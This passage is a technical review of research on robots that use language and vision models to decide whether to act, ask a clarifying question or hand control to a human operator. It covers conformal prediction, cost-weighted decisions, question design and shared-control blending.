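*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with language models. Its system, KnowNo, handles requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then prompts the model to choose one and records the probability it gives each letter. Comparing single letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences.

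Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, and the cutoff calculated from the calibration examples is 0.3. Both bowls are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.15, it would put the plastic bowl in without asking.

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks. In simulation, they gave a robot arm vague requests about blocks and bowls, such as moving "a few blocks", and aimed for 85% success. KnowNo came closer to this target than five alternatives. One of these, Simple Set, takes the model's probabilities without adjusting them and adds options, from most to least probable, until their total passes the target.

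The researchers also tested KnowNo on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen, again aiming for 85%.

| Method | Chose the right plan | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set, adjusted to match KnowNo's plans | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The gap between 87% and 76% comes from errors in the robot's movements. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it holds only if the robot can carry out the plan, the planner's text description includes every relevant object, and the person answers correctly. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E, the share of right plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86%.

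For multi-step tasks, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. The score for a sequence is based on the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, a real robot arm completed 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps.

People ask for clarification far less often. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that such requests make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. The KnowNo tests contained unusually many ambiguous requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a robot that asked at more than half of its steps would wear most people out. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by fine-tuning the planner so that fewer options pass the cutoff.

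Ivanova and colleagues also tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on their own benchmark of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In some pairs the robot should always ask, such as when a person might want either of two mugs. In others common sense gives the answer, such as using the toaster to toast bread, and a question would be annoying. All three methods struggled with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the probabilities language models assign to their answers are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. Conformal prediction can correct the error rate for such a model, but it can't make the model better at telling when it needs to ask.

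### Choosing among imagined outcomes

KnowNo may settle on a plan that the policy can't carry out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), which instead chooses among actions the policy is about to take.

The policy, a diffusion model, generates ten different action sequences. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show after an action, predicts the result of each. The two models alternate, with the policy using each predicted image to generate the next action chunk, until the outcome is clear enough to describe. A VLM then writes a short description, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above" to the list.

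Another VLM judges which description fits the instruction. Asked directly, it tends to be overconfident, so UPS splits the question in two. The VLM first lists what the operator might want and gives each intent θ a probability. It then estimates how well each option y fits each intent. The software combines the two:

P(y | instruction) = Σ P(y | θ) · P(θ | instruction)

One of the test instructions is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". Suppose the policy generates ten proposals, all for the right-hand hole. A VLM given only those proposals is likely to approve them. With UPS, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to the operator being right-handed and 0.1 to left-handed. If, under each intent, the matching option has a probability of 0.95 and the other option 0.05, the right-hand hole gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 and "none of the above" gets 0.14. The result therefore accounts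 for a possible left-handed operator, even though the policy never proposed the left-hand hole.

UPS then uses conformal prediction to set the cutoff. As in KnowNo, the score covers a whole sequence of decisions, here two or three. KnowNo needs only one acceptable option to pass the cutoff, but UPS bases its score on the least probable acceptable option, so that all of them should pass. If the operator says "move the cup to a bin" and either of two bins could be the right one, both should stay on the list so that the robot asks.

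The robot's next step depends on what remains:

- If one outcome remains, the robot executes the actions that lead to it.
- If several options remain, it asks a question, rewrites the instruction using the answer and judges the outcomes again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement. A small additional network learns from these corrections, and the researchers then recalibrate the system.

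### How well UPS worked

Yuan and colleagues calibrated UPS on 80 scenarios per task, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and aimed to keep every correct option in 85% of cases. They tested it on a simulated task, placing a square nut on a peg, and on two tasks with a real arm, placing a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. UPS reached the 85% target while asking fewer needless questions than versions that used the VLM's own probabilities directly. Having the VLM reason step by step first often worsened the results, because it then classified nearly everything as ambiguous.

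The success rates below come from 20 trials each, so one trial changes a rate by 5 percentage points. Forewarn is an earlier method in which a VLM picks an imagined outcome without calibration.

| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Simulated nut, clear | Simulated nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| UPS, with questions | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
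| UPS, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

For clear instructions, most of the improvement came from imagining the outcomes, which Forewarn does too. Calibration and questions mattered when the instruction was ambiguous. In the ambiguous cup trials, Forewarn approved a wrong action 40% of the time, compared with 10% for UPS. The same benefit didn't appear in simulation, where wrong actions were about as common with UPS (20%) as with Forewarn (15%). Forewarn scored zero there mainly because it was underconfident, rejecting good actions in 60% of trials.

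The final success rates in simulation also fall well short of 85%. The guarantee depends on the imagined outcomes and their descriptions being accurate. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the world model's difficulty in predicting precise contact between objects.

They also compared how much of each trial a person spent correcting the robot under three ways of deciding when to step in.

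| When a person takes over | Cup | Block | Simulated nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| When only "none of the above" remains (UPS) | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| When the person watching sees fit | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| When several copies of the policy disagree | 16% | 26% | 27% |

In these figures, each question counts as one time step of control. Reading and answering a question takes much longer, so the figures understate the effort UPS requires.

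### What the guarantee does not cover

A 90% guarantee is an average over many instructions, so the rate for a particular instruction can be lower. If 80% of an operator's instructions are clear and the robot keeps the right option for 95% of those, it can keep the right option for only 70% of the ambiguous ones and still average 90%. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples. With only 19 examples, about one set in twelve would give a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using 400 examples and a slightly stricter cutoff, which makes them 99% sure of having a set that meets the target.

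The guarantee also requires new instructions to resemble the calibration examples. A different kitchen, a new operator or an updated policy can break it without any visible sign. Recalibrating helps, and UPS does this after each round of learning, but someone has to label the new examples.

The right option may also be missing from the list. An entry such as "none of the above" is reliable only if the calibration examples included enough cases where the right option was missing. In UPS, this entry can mean either that the policy can't produce the right outcome or that it can, but the ten proposals missed it.

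Finally, the method treats all errors as equal. Leaving out the right bowl counts as one error whether the result is lukewarm soup or a fire. In the jug example, the two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in both rows of the table, so no cutoff on probability alone gives the better decision in both. A cutoff of 0.3 keeps one option, so the robot acts in both cases and risks the stock. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps both options, so the robot asks in both cases.

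### Taking unequal harms into account

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a prediction set does not quantify risk. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that a cautious decision maker who knows only the set should choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the coffee jug and the stock jug are both in the set, the worst-case loss is 5 for emptying the coffee, 100 for emptying the stock and 1 for asking, so the robot asks. But if only the stock jug is in the set, the worst-case loss from emptying it appears to be zero.

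Kiyani and colleagues therefore also design the sets around the costs. Their method seeks the best result the decision maker can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This can still ignore a rare disaster. If acting on a single instruction has a 10% chance of losing the stock, it does no harm in the other 90% of cases, so the result looks equally good whether the stock is worth 100 or 10,000. Kiyani and colleagues note that a decision maker who wants the lowest average cost should use calibrated probabilities instead.

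Derner takes this approach in *CATWAY*, which estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then uses this table to pick the response with the lowest expected loss.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it when the probability of "clear" exceeds 5/6. The threshold rises to 18/19 if the alternative to "clear" is "unsafe". An operator with different priorities can change the penalties behind these thresholds without retraining anything.

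Usable probabilities are hard to get from models that give the same answer nearly every time. Even after ten votes for "clear", a designer has to leave some probability for the other three conditions, usually by adding a small constant ν to each count. This gives "clear" a probability of (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν). With ν at 0.4, the expected loss is 0.97 for executing and 1.00 for asking, so the robot executes. With ν at 0.5, the expected loss for executing rises to 1.17, so the robot asks. For two of the six model configurations, the value fitted to the calibration data was just high enough that the robot asked about every clear instruction. To address this, Derner combines the votes with the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, using a regression fitted to 432 labelled instructions.

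On other household instructions, this reduced the average penalty to 0.28, compared with 0.57 for a prompt that listed the penalties and 0.83 for a plain prompt. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. But it immediately executed only 72% of clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

Derner also compared it with a conformal rule based on KnowNo, which averaged 0.40 on the household instructions. On instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, with no new calibration, the two were nearly equal, at 0.052 and 0.053. The conformal rule executed no unsafe instructions either. Weighing the costs is better in principle, but so far the measured advantage is clear only for some models and in the setting used for calibration. All of these tests used text descriptions rather than moving robots.

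*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff by counting failed tasks instead of missing labels. It adds a small network to a VLA to predict how far the VLA's next action will be from an expert's. If the predicted distance exceeds the cutoff, the robot asks the expert for the action. The researchers test each candidate cutoff on held-out tasks and approve only those with few enough failures to be confident that the failure rate is below a target. For example, with one candidate, a 10% target and a 5% risk of wrongly approving it, at most one of 50 runs could fail. They use the approved cutoff that leads to the fewest requests. On LIBERO, this raised success by 9 to 11 percentage points, though an expert supplied some of the actions. The network predicts errors in movement, so it could miss a smooth, expert-like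 reach for the wrong jug.

### Why varied movements do not mean unclear intent

Measuring how much the policy's proposed movements vary would avoid the need for a judge, but like the other checks on a policy's movements, it can mislead. If the operator says "empty the stock jug" and the policy grasps the jug 4 centimetres left of centre half the time and 4 centimetres right of centre otherwise, the variance of the grasp position is 16 square centimetres, even though every grasp serves the same goal. If the operator says only "empty the jug", which could mean either jug, and the policy always grasps the coffee jug in the same place, the variance is zero. A robot that asked when the variance was high would therefore ask about the clear instruction and act on the ambiguous one.

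The total variance of an action a has two parts:

Var(a) = E[Var(a | g)] + Var(E[a | g])

The variation in movements consists of the average variation among movements towards the same goal g and the variation between goals. Only the variation between goals relates to which goal the operator wants, and even that may mostly reflect the training data.

Averaging over a long task can also hide a brief period of uncertainty, as *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) warns. If a policy's entropy is 2 for the 5 steps when it chooses a jug and 0.1 for the other 95, the average is about 0.2, the same as for a policy that is mildly unsure throughout.

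Human corrections in the UPS experiments fit this account. They took up two to five times as much of each trial when the robot asked for help based on disagreement between copies of its policy as when it asked based on outcomes, partly because different movements can all end well. UPS merges proposals that lead to the same result, so ten ways of grasping a cup become one option. But if there are two jugs and all ten proposals head for the same one, merging them gives no information about the other, and the robot depends on its separate estimate of what the operator might want.

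## Choosing what to look at and what to ask

A robot that is too unsure to act has to decide how to get the missing information. It can move its camera, ask the operator, or look first and then ask.

In the kitchen, suppose the robot is 90% sure that the operator wants the old coffee emptied, but cannot see which jug holds it. The penalties are the same as before (100 for wrongly emptying the stock, 5 for wrongly emptying the coffee, 1 for a question), plus 0.2 for moving the camera above the jugs. If the robot looks and then empties the coffee, its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. Asking "the left jug or the right one?" carries a penalty of at least 1, so the robot should look.

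If the robot is only 70% sure, looking and then acting has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.7. Asking at once would have the lowest expected loss if answers were always right, but if 5% of left-or-right answers are wrong, its expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 5) ≈ 4.6. A robot that has looked can ask "the coffee or the stock?" instead. If only 0.5% of those answers are wrong, looking and then asking has an expected loss of 0.2 + 1 + 0.005 × 71.5 ≈ 1.6, slightly less than looking and then acting. The robot should therefore look first even though it will still ask, because looking lets it ask a question that the operator is less likely to answer wrongly.

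### Look, ask or select

In Liu and Yang's system, a vision-language model decides after every image whether to observe from a new viewpoint, ask the user a question or select an object. It can look and ask as often as necessary. Liu and Yang compared the system with three methods that keep the camera still until they have chosen an object. They tested each method once in each of nine tabletop scenes.

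| Problem | Scenes | Look, ask or select | Ask about one candidate at a time | Offer several candidates | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail hidden or hard to read | 5 | 5 correct | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Operator's preference unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Target out of view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first five scenes, asking was as accurate as looking, but it made the operator do work the robot could have done by looking. The operator had already said which object they wanted, such as the box with the letter A on top, and the robot asked because it could not see the letter.

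When the robot did not know the operator's preference, it asked better questions if it looked first, as in the medicine example above. In one trial, a robot that had not looked asked whether the person meant the object on the right with a colourful pattern. The person answered with the name of the medicine, and the robot repeated the question word for word.

Each method had one trial per scene, so these results illustrate the differences but don't measure them precisely. Liu and Yang also leave out cases where the operator and the camera disagree. An operator might say the left jug holds stock when it looks like coffee on camera, and either could be right.

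Deciding where to look is harder when the operator hasn't named an object. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system for requests such as "I'm thirsty". GPT-5 identifies what kind of object would meet the request, and a faster part of the system compares objects in view with stored pictures of suitable ones. The robot uses the best match if its similarity score exceeds 0.85. If not, it checks a longer list of detections. A score above 0.75 suggests that the object is visible but too far away to recognise, so the robot approaches the area where uncertain detections cluster. Otherwise, it looks for a place where the object might be hidden.

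AIDE planned correctly in more than 80% of tests and can update its decision ten times a second. But its search could still end at a suitable object that isn't the one the operator prefers, such as a bottle of water when they wanted coffee.

### How much an answer can tell the robot

Once a robot has decided to ask, it can compare questions by information gain, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. For a question a about a set of candidates C,

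IG(a) = H(C) − Σ p(v) · H(C | a = v)

where v is a possible answer, p(v) is its probability and H is entropy, measured here in bits.

When four objects are equally likely to be the one the operator means, the entropy is 2 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits them two and two leaves 1 bit of uncertainty whatever the answer, so it yields 1 bit of information. A question that splits them three and one leaves three objects (1.58 bits) three-quarters of the time and one object (0 bits) otherwise. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the question yields 0.81 bits. Asking "Which colour?" yields the full 2 bits if each object is a different colour.

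A question that divides the objects into equal groups is not always the most informative. If four objects have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, asking whether the operator means the most likely one yields 0.88 bits of information, compared with 0.72 for a question that splits them two and two.

These figures assume that every answer is correct. If people get the two-and-two question wrong 10% of the time, it yields 0.53 bits instead of 1, which is less than an error-free three-and-one question. At an error rate of about 3%, the two questions are equally informative. A question that would yield more information if every answer were correct can therefore be worse if people find it hard to answer.

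### Questions people can answer

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) take some account of this difficulty in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*. They had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close the picture and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Printed text ranked first for books, drinks and snacks, colour for cups and bins, and shape for soft toys. Size ranked last and material second to last for all six kinds of object.

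Their system has a VLM list each candidate's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The system then calculates each feature's information gain, assuming all candidates are equally likely, and chooses the feature with the highest gain. If features tie, it uses the one people ranked as most memorable. The VLM then writes a question that includes the possible answers, such as "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

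In an online test with 120 scenes, people's answers to the new system's questions led to the right object 88.5% of the time. The rate was 79.4% when the VLM wrote its own question freely and 73.7% when it had to choose a single feature by itself. Participants also found the new system's questions easiest to answer, giving them an average rank of 1.36 out of 3.

Terashima and colleagues did not test a version that used information gain without the memorability ranking, so their results do not show how much the ranking helped. They also chose scenes in which one good question was enough and assumed that the robot had detected every object. Participants could see the picture while answering, whereas an operator in another room would have to remember the scene.

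This system uses memorability only to break ties. It would ask about material rather than colour if the material question were even slightly more informative, although people are more likely to remember the colour. Including each feature's error rate in the information gain would avoid this, but someone would have to measure those rates.

### Wrong answers

In *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot searches an unfamiliar home for a particular piece of furniture, such as one cabinet among several. It normally collects five candidates before asking a question. It then takes the two most similar candidates, finds a property that they share and the others lack, and asks whether the target has it. If all five candidates are equally likely, the answer provides 0.97 bits of information.

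On the main test set, ProCompNav found the right object in 23.7% of episodes and asked an average of 2.2 questions. A version that asked open-ended questions about each candidate succeeded in 17.5% and averaged 4.1 questions. In 436 of ProCompNav's 634 failures, the robot had never collected the target as a candidate, so its questions were not the cause.

The researchers then corrupted some of the simulated user's answers. When they reversed 20% of the yes-or-no answers, ProCompNav's success rate fell to 17.1%. When they instead replaced 20% with "I don't know", it fell less, to 21.2%, and the robot asked more questions. Changing one detail in 20% of the open-ended answers barely affected the version that asks open-ended questions, which still succeeded in 16.9% of episodes, because the rest of each answer remained useful.

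A reversed answer does so much harm because ProCompNav permanently discards every candidate that doesn't fit it. A robot using Bayes' rule would only lower their probabilities. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates, 10% of answers are wrong, and two questions each split the candidates in half. The candidate that fits both answers then has a probability of 0.81, two others have 0.09 each, and the last has 0.01. The robot can ask again if 0.81 is too low for the action it is considering, and a later answer can raise the probability of a candidate that an earlier one made unlikely.

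### Questions that omit the right option

In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, the operator wanted digestive tablets that were outside the camera's view. A robot that had not moved its camera offered a white object on the left and a black one on the right. The operator chose the white object, and the robot selected the wrong medicine.

The operator's answer sounded definite, but the correct answer was not among the options. If there is a 20% chance that the target is out of view, and people pick a listed option even when it is, their choice leaves that chance at 20%. An "option not listed here", like the one in KnowNo, helps only if the robot tells the operator that they can choose it.

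The robot that could look also first offered two visible medicines, but it added that the digestive tablets were not in view. When the operator repeated the tablets' name, the robot kept searching and found them. Similarly, if an answer rules out every candidate, ProCompNav explores until it finds another and checks it against the earlier answers.

### One system that talks and moves

Most of the systems above stop once they have identified the object. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines conversation and movement in one system, using a small VLM with 2 billion parameters to talk to the operator and a diffusion model to move the arm.

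The VLM first produces a marker that classifies the instruction as ambiguous or clear. If it is ambiguous, the arm waits while the VLM asks a question, adds the answer to the conversation and classifies the instruction again. Once the intent is clear, the VLM writes out a complete instruction, so "put the fruit on the plate" might become "put the peach on the plate". It then produces a marker for acting or, if the peach is missing, for rejecting the request.

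The complete instruction passes to the diffusion model through an adapter. Each instruction arrives as a list of numbers x, which the adapter rescales and shifts according to the image o:

x′ = γ(o) · x + δ(o)

This makes similar instructions easier to tell apart. With a simpler connection that averaged the numbers, the representations of different fruit instructions were more than 95% similar, and every trial failed. Even if the VLM had asked the right question and understood the answer, the arm would have received almost the same signal for an apple as for a peach.

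In the first of two training stages, the VLM learns from 1,150 conversations that a larger model generated from images of the robot's tasks. Each conversation contains an ambiguous instruction, one to three questions with answers, and the complete instruction. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the VLM and train the adapter and the diffusion model on 410 demonstrations. When they kept training the VLM during this stage, it lost its ability to hold the conversation.

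Tests of the system on a real arm covered 11 tasks, including pouring, stacking and dropping a cube into a slot, with 20 trials of each.

| System | Instruction received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| π0 | Clear | 79.1% |
| 72-billion-parameter VLM with π0 | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| π0-FAST | Clear | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Clear | 20.5% |
| 72-billion-parameter VLM with preset actions | Ambiguous | 8.6% |

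The leads over the second and third systems are 8 and 10 trials out of 220, which could be chance. The result is still useful, because a much smaller VLM did about as well as the large one. Ask-to-Clarify succeeded about as often when Lin and colleagues gave it the clear instruction directly, so the conversation caused few of its failures. The table does not show how often the system would ask needless questions, since it received only ambiguous instructions in these trials. The training conversations also came from the same kinds of scenes as the tests.

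### A new instruction during a task

Operators often add requests while the robot is busy. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among four responses. If the robot is already in the bedroom, it can add "switch off the bedside lamp too" to its current visit. It can queue a request for another room. It puts an emergency, such as a smoke alarm, ahead of its current task. If the operator says "turn off the lamp too" and the home has several lamps, the robot asks which one.

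CIRRA first uses a language model to check whether the request specifies one action and one location. If either is missing, it asks the operator to clarify and offers a short list of possibilities. It then breaks the request into steps and checks whether the existing plan already includes a visit to that location. The existing steps stay in order, and the language model only checks for conflicts and chooses where to insert the new steps.

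CIRRA also limits when a change can take effect. The robot can stop some actions immediately. Others have to reach a safe point, such as after placing the current cube on a stack, and a few have to finish, such as putting a ball into a can held in the robot's other hand. An order to stop needs separate treatment because, if pouring counted as an action that must finish, the robot would empty the whole jug before responding.

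Using Qwen3-8B, CIRRA chose the labelled response in 74.2% of 120 written scenarios, compared with 59.2% when the language model chose directly and 44.2% for the best method that rewrote the plan. With the larger Qwen3-32B, CIRRA reached 91.6% and direct choice 87.5%, so CIRRA's lead over direct choice fell from 15 percentage points to about 4.

Some of the labels are debatable. Nine of the 21 scenarios that call for a question do so because a vague destination never counts as a particular room under the benchmark's rules. "The kitchen recycling goes out too" is therefore labeled ambiguous, although many households would find it clear.

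The team also ran 125 trials on a Unitree G1 humanoid working at two tables. CIRRA interrupted the current action at the correct moment every time, while the other methods averaged at most 51.6%. Those methods did not consider which actions were safe to interrupt, so the gap mainly shows the value of that information. The robot trials did not test clarifying questions.

### What questions cost the operator

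Kwon and colleagues compared question styles with 20 people, who saw a picture of a target and answered a robot's questions about it. They took a median of 2.69 seconds to press a button for "yes", "no" or "don't know", and 9.25 seconds to type an answer to an open-ended question. All 20 preferred the buttons. But each person answered 13 button questions and 27 open-ended ones, so they may have preferred the buttons partly because there were fewer button questions. Speaking an answer might also take less effort than typing it.

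The study also revealed a problem with simulated users. The language model playing the user in the navigation tests answered open-ended questions at length, often describing a cabinet's colour, finish and surroundings. In the human study, 89% of the open-ended answers contained three words or fewer. Simulations can therefore overstate the effort of answering open-ended questions and may give the robot more information than a real operator would.

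In a second study by Kwon and colleagues, 20 people could do other work while a robot searched. The robot either asked three questions in a row after nearly three minutes or asked one question roughly every minute. Fourteen people preferred to answer the questions together. If people had no overall preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a different preference when the questions concerned what people were doing. Eighteen participants wearing smart glasses put away household objects in a simulated home. The robot asked about ownership, use and storage, either while they handled the objects or after they finished. In a third condition, it asked nothing and participants decided what to teach it. Participants rated each burden from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

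| Burden | Participant decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Eleven participants most preferred being asked questions during the task, five preferred being asked afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. The evidence that questions during the task interrupted people more is weak, because the overall difference in interruption scores was not statistically significant. One participant was already handling later objects while the robot was still asking about the first, so slow processing may have added to the disruption.

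These two studies do not necessarily conflict. In EgoAsk, people could answer by looking at the object in their hands, whereas the questions in Kwon and colleagues' second study interrupted unrelated work. EgoAsk's questions also prepare the robot for future requests rather than clarify a current one. If the robot learns which cup belongs to the operator, it may not need to ask when they later say "bring me my cup". A question that clarifies a current request, such as which jug to empty, has to be asked before the robot acts.

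Earlier research also found that timing matters. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies. In an experiment by Bailey and colleagues, people working on a computer were slower, made more errors and felt more anxious when they were interrupted in the middle of a task than at a natural break. In a study by Mannem and colleagues, the timing and content of a robot's questions and its distance from its human teammates all affected performance. People also rated robots that interrupted them as less usable.

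Terashima and colleagues tested letting the operator start the correction. Their robot waiter took orders and delivered items, and customers could press a single button when something went wrong. The robot then used a language model to work out the mistake and try again. It succeeded in 21 of 38 tasks (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Only eight of the 43 successes depended on the button. Without those eight, the success rate would still have been 70%, so about half of the improvement came from something else, perhaps differences between the people in each condition.

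Average anxiety was also lower with the button, at 2.2 out of 5 compared with 3.1. A button like this would help if the kitchen robot picked up the wrong jug and the operator noticed before it started to pour. Some of the waiter's customers did not notice its mistakes and never pressed the button.

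## Combining operator commands with a learned policy

The waiter's button signals only that something is wrong. An operator with a joystick can also steer the robot towards what they want while it keeps moving. The robot then has two candidate movements at every moment, the operator's and the policy's, and often has to combine them before it has inferred the goal.

### Averaging the two movements

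The usual rule is linear blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out as a general framework in 2013. The robot executes

a = α · (policy's action) + (1 − α) · (operator's action)

where the arbitration weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the operator has full control, and at 1 the policy does. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, credit Dragan and Srinivasa with showing that many older methods, including automatic takeover, amount to blending with a particular choice of α.

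Choosing α is the hard part. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), the right value depends on the task, the operator's skill, intent and preferences, and the policy's uncertainty, among other things. Many systems raise α only once they estimate that one goal is clearly more likely than the others. In the version Javdani and colleagues tested, confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cutoff, so the robot gave no help until the gripper was within D of a target.

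Blending can also turn two safe movements into a collision. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the jugs and blocks everything within 2 units of the straight path. The operator steers 3 units to the left and the policy steers 4 units to the right, and either route would clear the vase. With α at 0.5, the gripper goes 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 units to the right and hits it. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that the policy chooses a single best movement without taking the operator into account, and blending then averages that movement with the operator's. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that these failures can be very hard to predict. A separate collision check could stop the arm before it hits the vase, but the arm would then be stuck even though both original routes were clear.

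### Helping towards several goals at once

A robot can often help before it knows the goal. Javdani and colleagues' method, hindsight optimization, chooses the action a that minimises

Σ P(g) · Q(a, g)

where P(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, and Q(a, g) is the cost of taking action a now plus the lowest possible cost of reaching g afterwards. CLIPS picks its actions by a similar average. The calculation assumes that the robot will learn the true goal immediately after this step, which makes it fast enough to repeat 50 times a second. The drawback is that it gives no credit to a movement whose only benefit is to reveal the goal. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the operator's steering keeps supplying information anyway.

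When the gripper is far from any object, the resulting movement is roughly an average of full-speed steps towards each goal, weighted by probability. If the two jugs are equally probable and lie 30° to the left and right of straight ahead, the sideways parts cancel and the gripper moves forward at 87% of full speed. If they are instead on opposite sides of the gripper, the steps cancel and the robot waits for the operator. Once the probabilities are 0.86 for the coffee and 0.14 for the stock, it moves towards the coffee at 0.86 − 0.14 = 72% of full speed.

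As in CLIPS, the robot must not count its own actions as evidence of the goal. Otherwise, acting on a slight preference for the coffee would strengthen that preference.

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with blending in two studies. In the first, ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joystick less with hindsight optimization, but they felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though the difference was not significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own".

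In the second, harder task, participants lined up a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. The analysis covered 22 able-bodied people. Hindsight optimization was faster and more successful than either blending or plain teleoperation, and participants preferred it to blending. Blending was not significantly faster or more successful than teleoperation, because for 69% of the time it could not confidently predict which bite the person wanted. The slowest step, turning the fork to point downwards, came first and was the same for every bite. Similarly, both jugs may need the gripper turned the same way, so the kitchen robot could do that before it knew which one to lift.

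A fully autonomous version was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

### Blending with a VLA

Unlike these methods, a VLA doesn't need a list of goals or a cost function for each. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blended the output of the VLA π0.5 with an operator's joystick commands, without retraining the model or inferring a goal. π0.5 had full control whenever the operator wasn't using the joystick.

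They compared three rules for what happens when the operator does steer. With takeover, α drops to 0 and the operator has full control. With equal blending, α is 0.5. The agreement rule sets

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 · cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the operator's movement and the policy's. When they point the same way, the policy gets 99.8% of the control, and when they are opposite it gets 0.2%. At right angles they share control equally. Opening and closing the gripper follows separate rules, so that the policy does not immediately reverse the operator's choice.

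Fourteen able-bodied people tried two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also tried two tasks with a real robot arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. They rated their workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Control | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | n/a | n/a |
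| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

With all three rules, participants steered less than half the time on average. Equal blending did not help in simulation, probably because one task required a long movement in the direction opposite to the VLA's. If the operator commands one unit left and the VLA commands one unit right, the average is no movement.

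The gains in success depend on how hard teleoperation is. Participants watched the real arm through a webcam and had 50 seconds per attempt. When an expert did three other tasks in the same room as the arm, teleoperation alone succeeded every time, compared with 98.3% for the agreement rule and 93.3% for equal blending.

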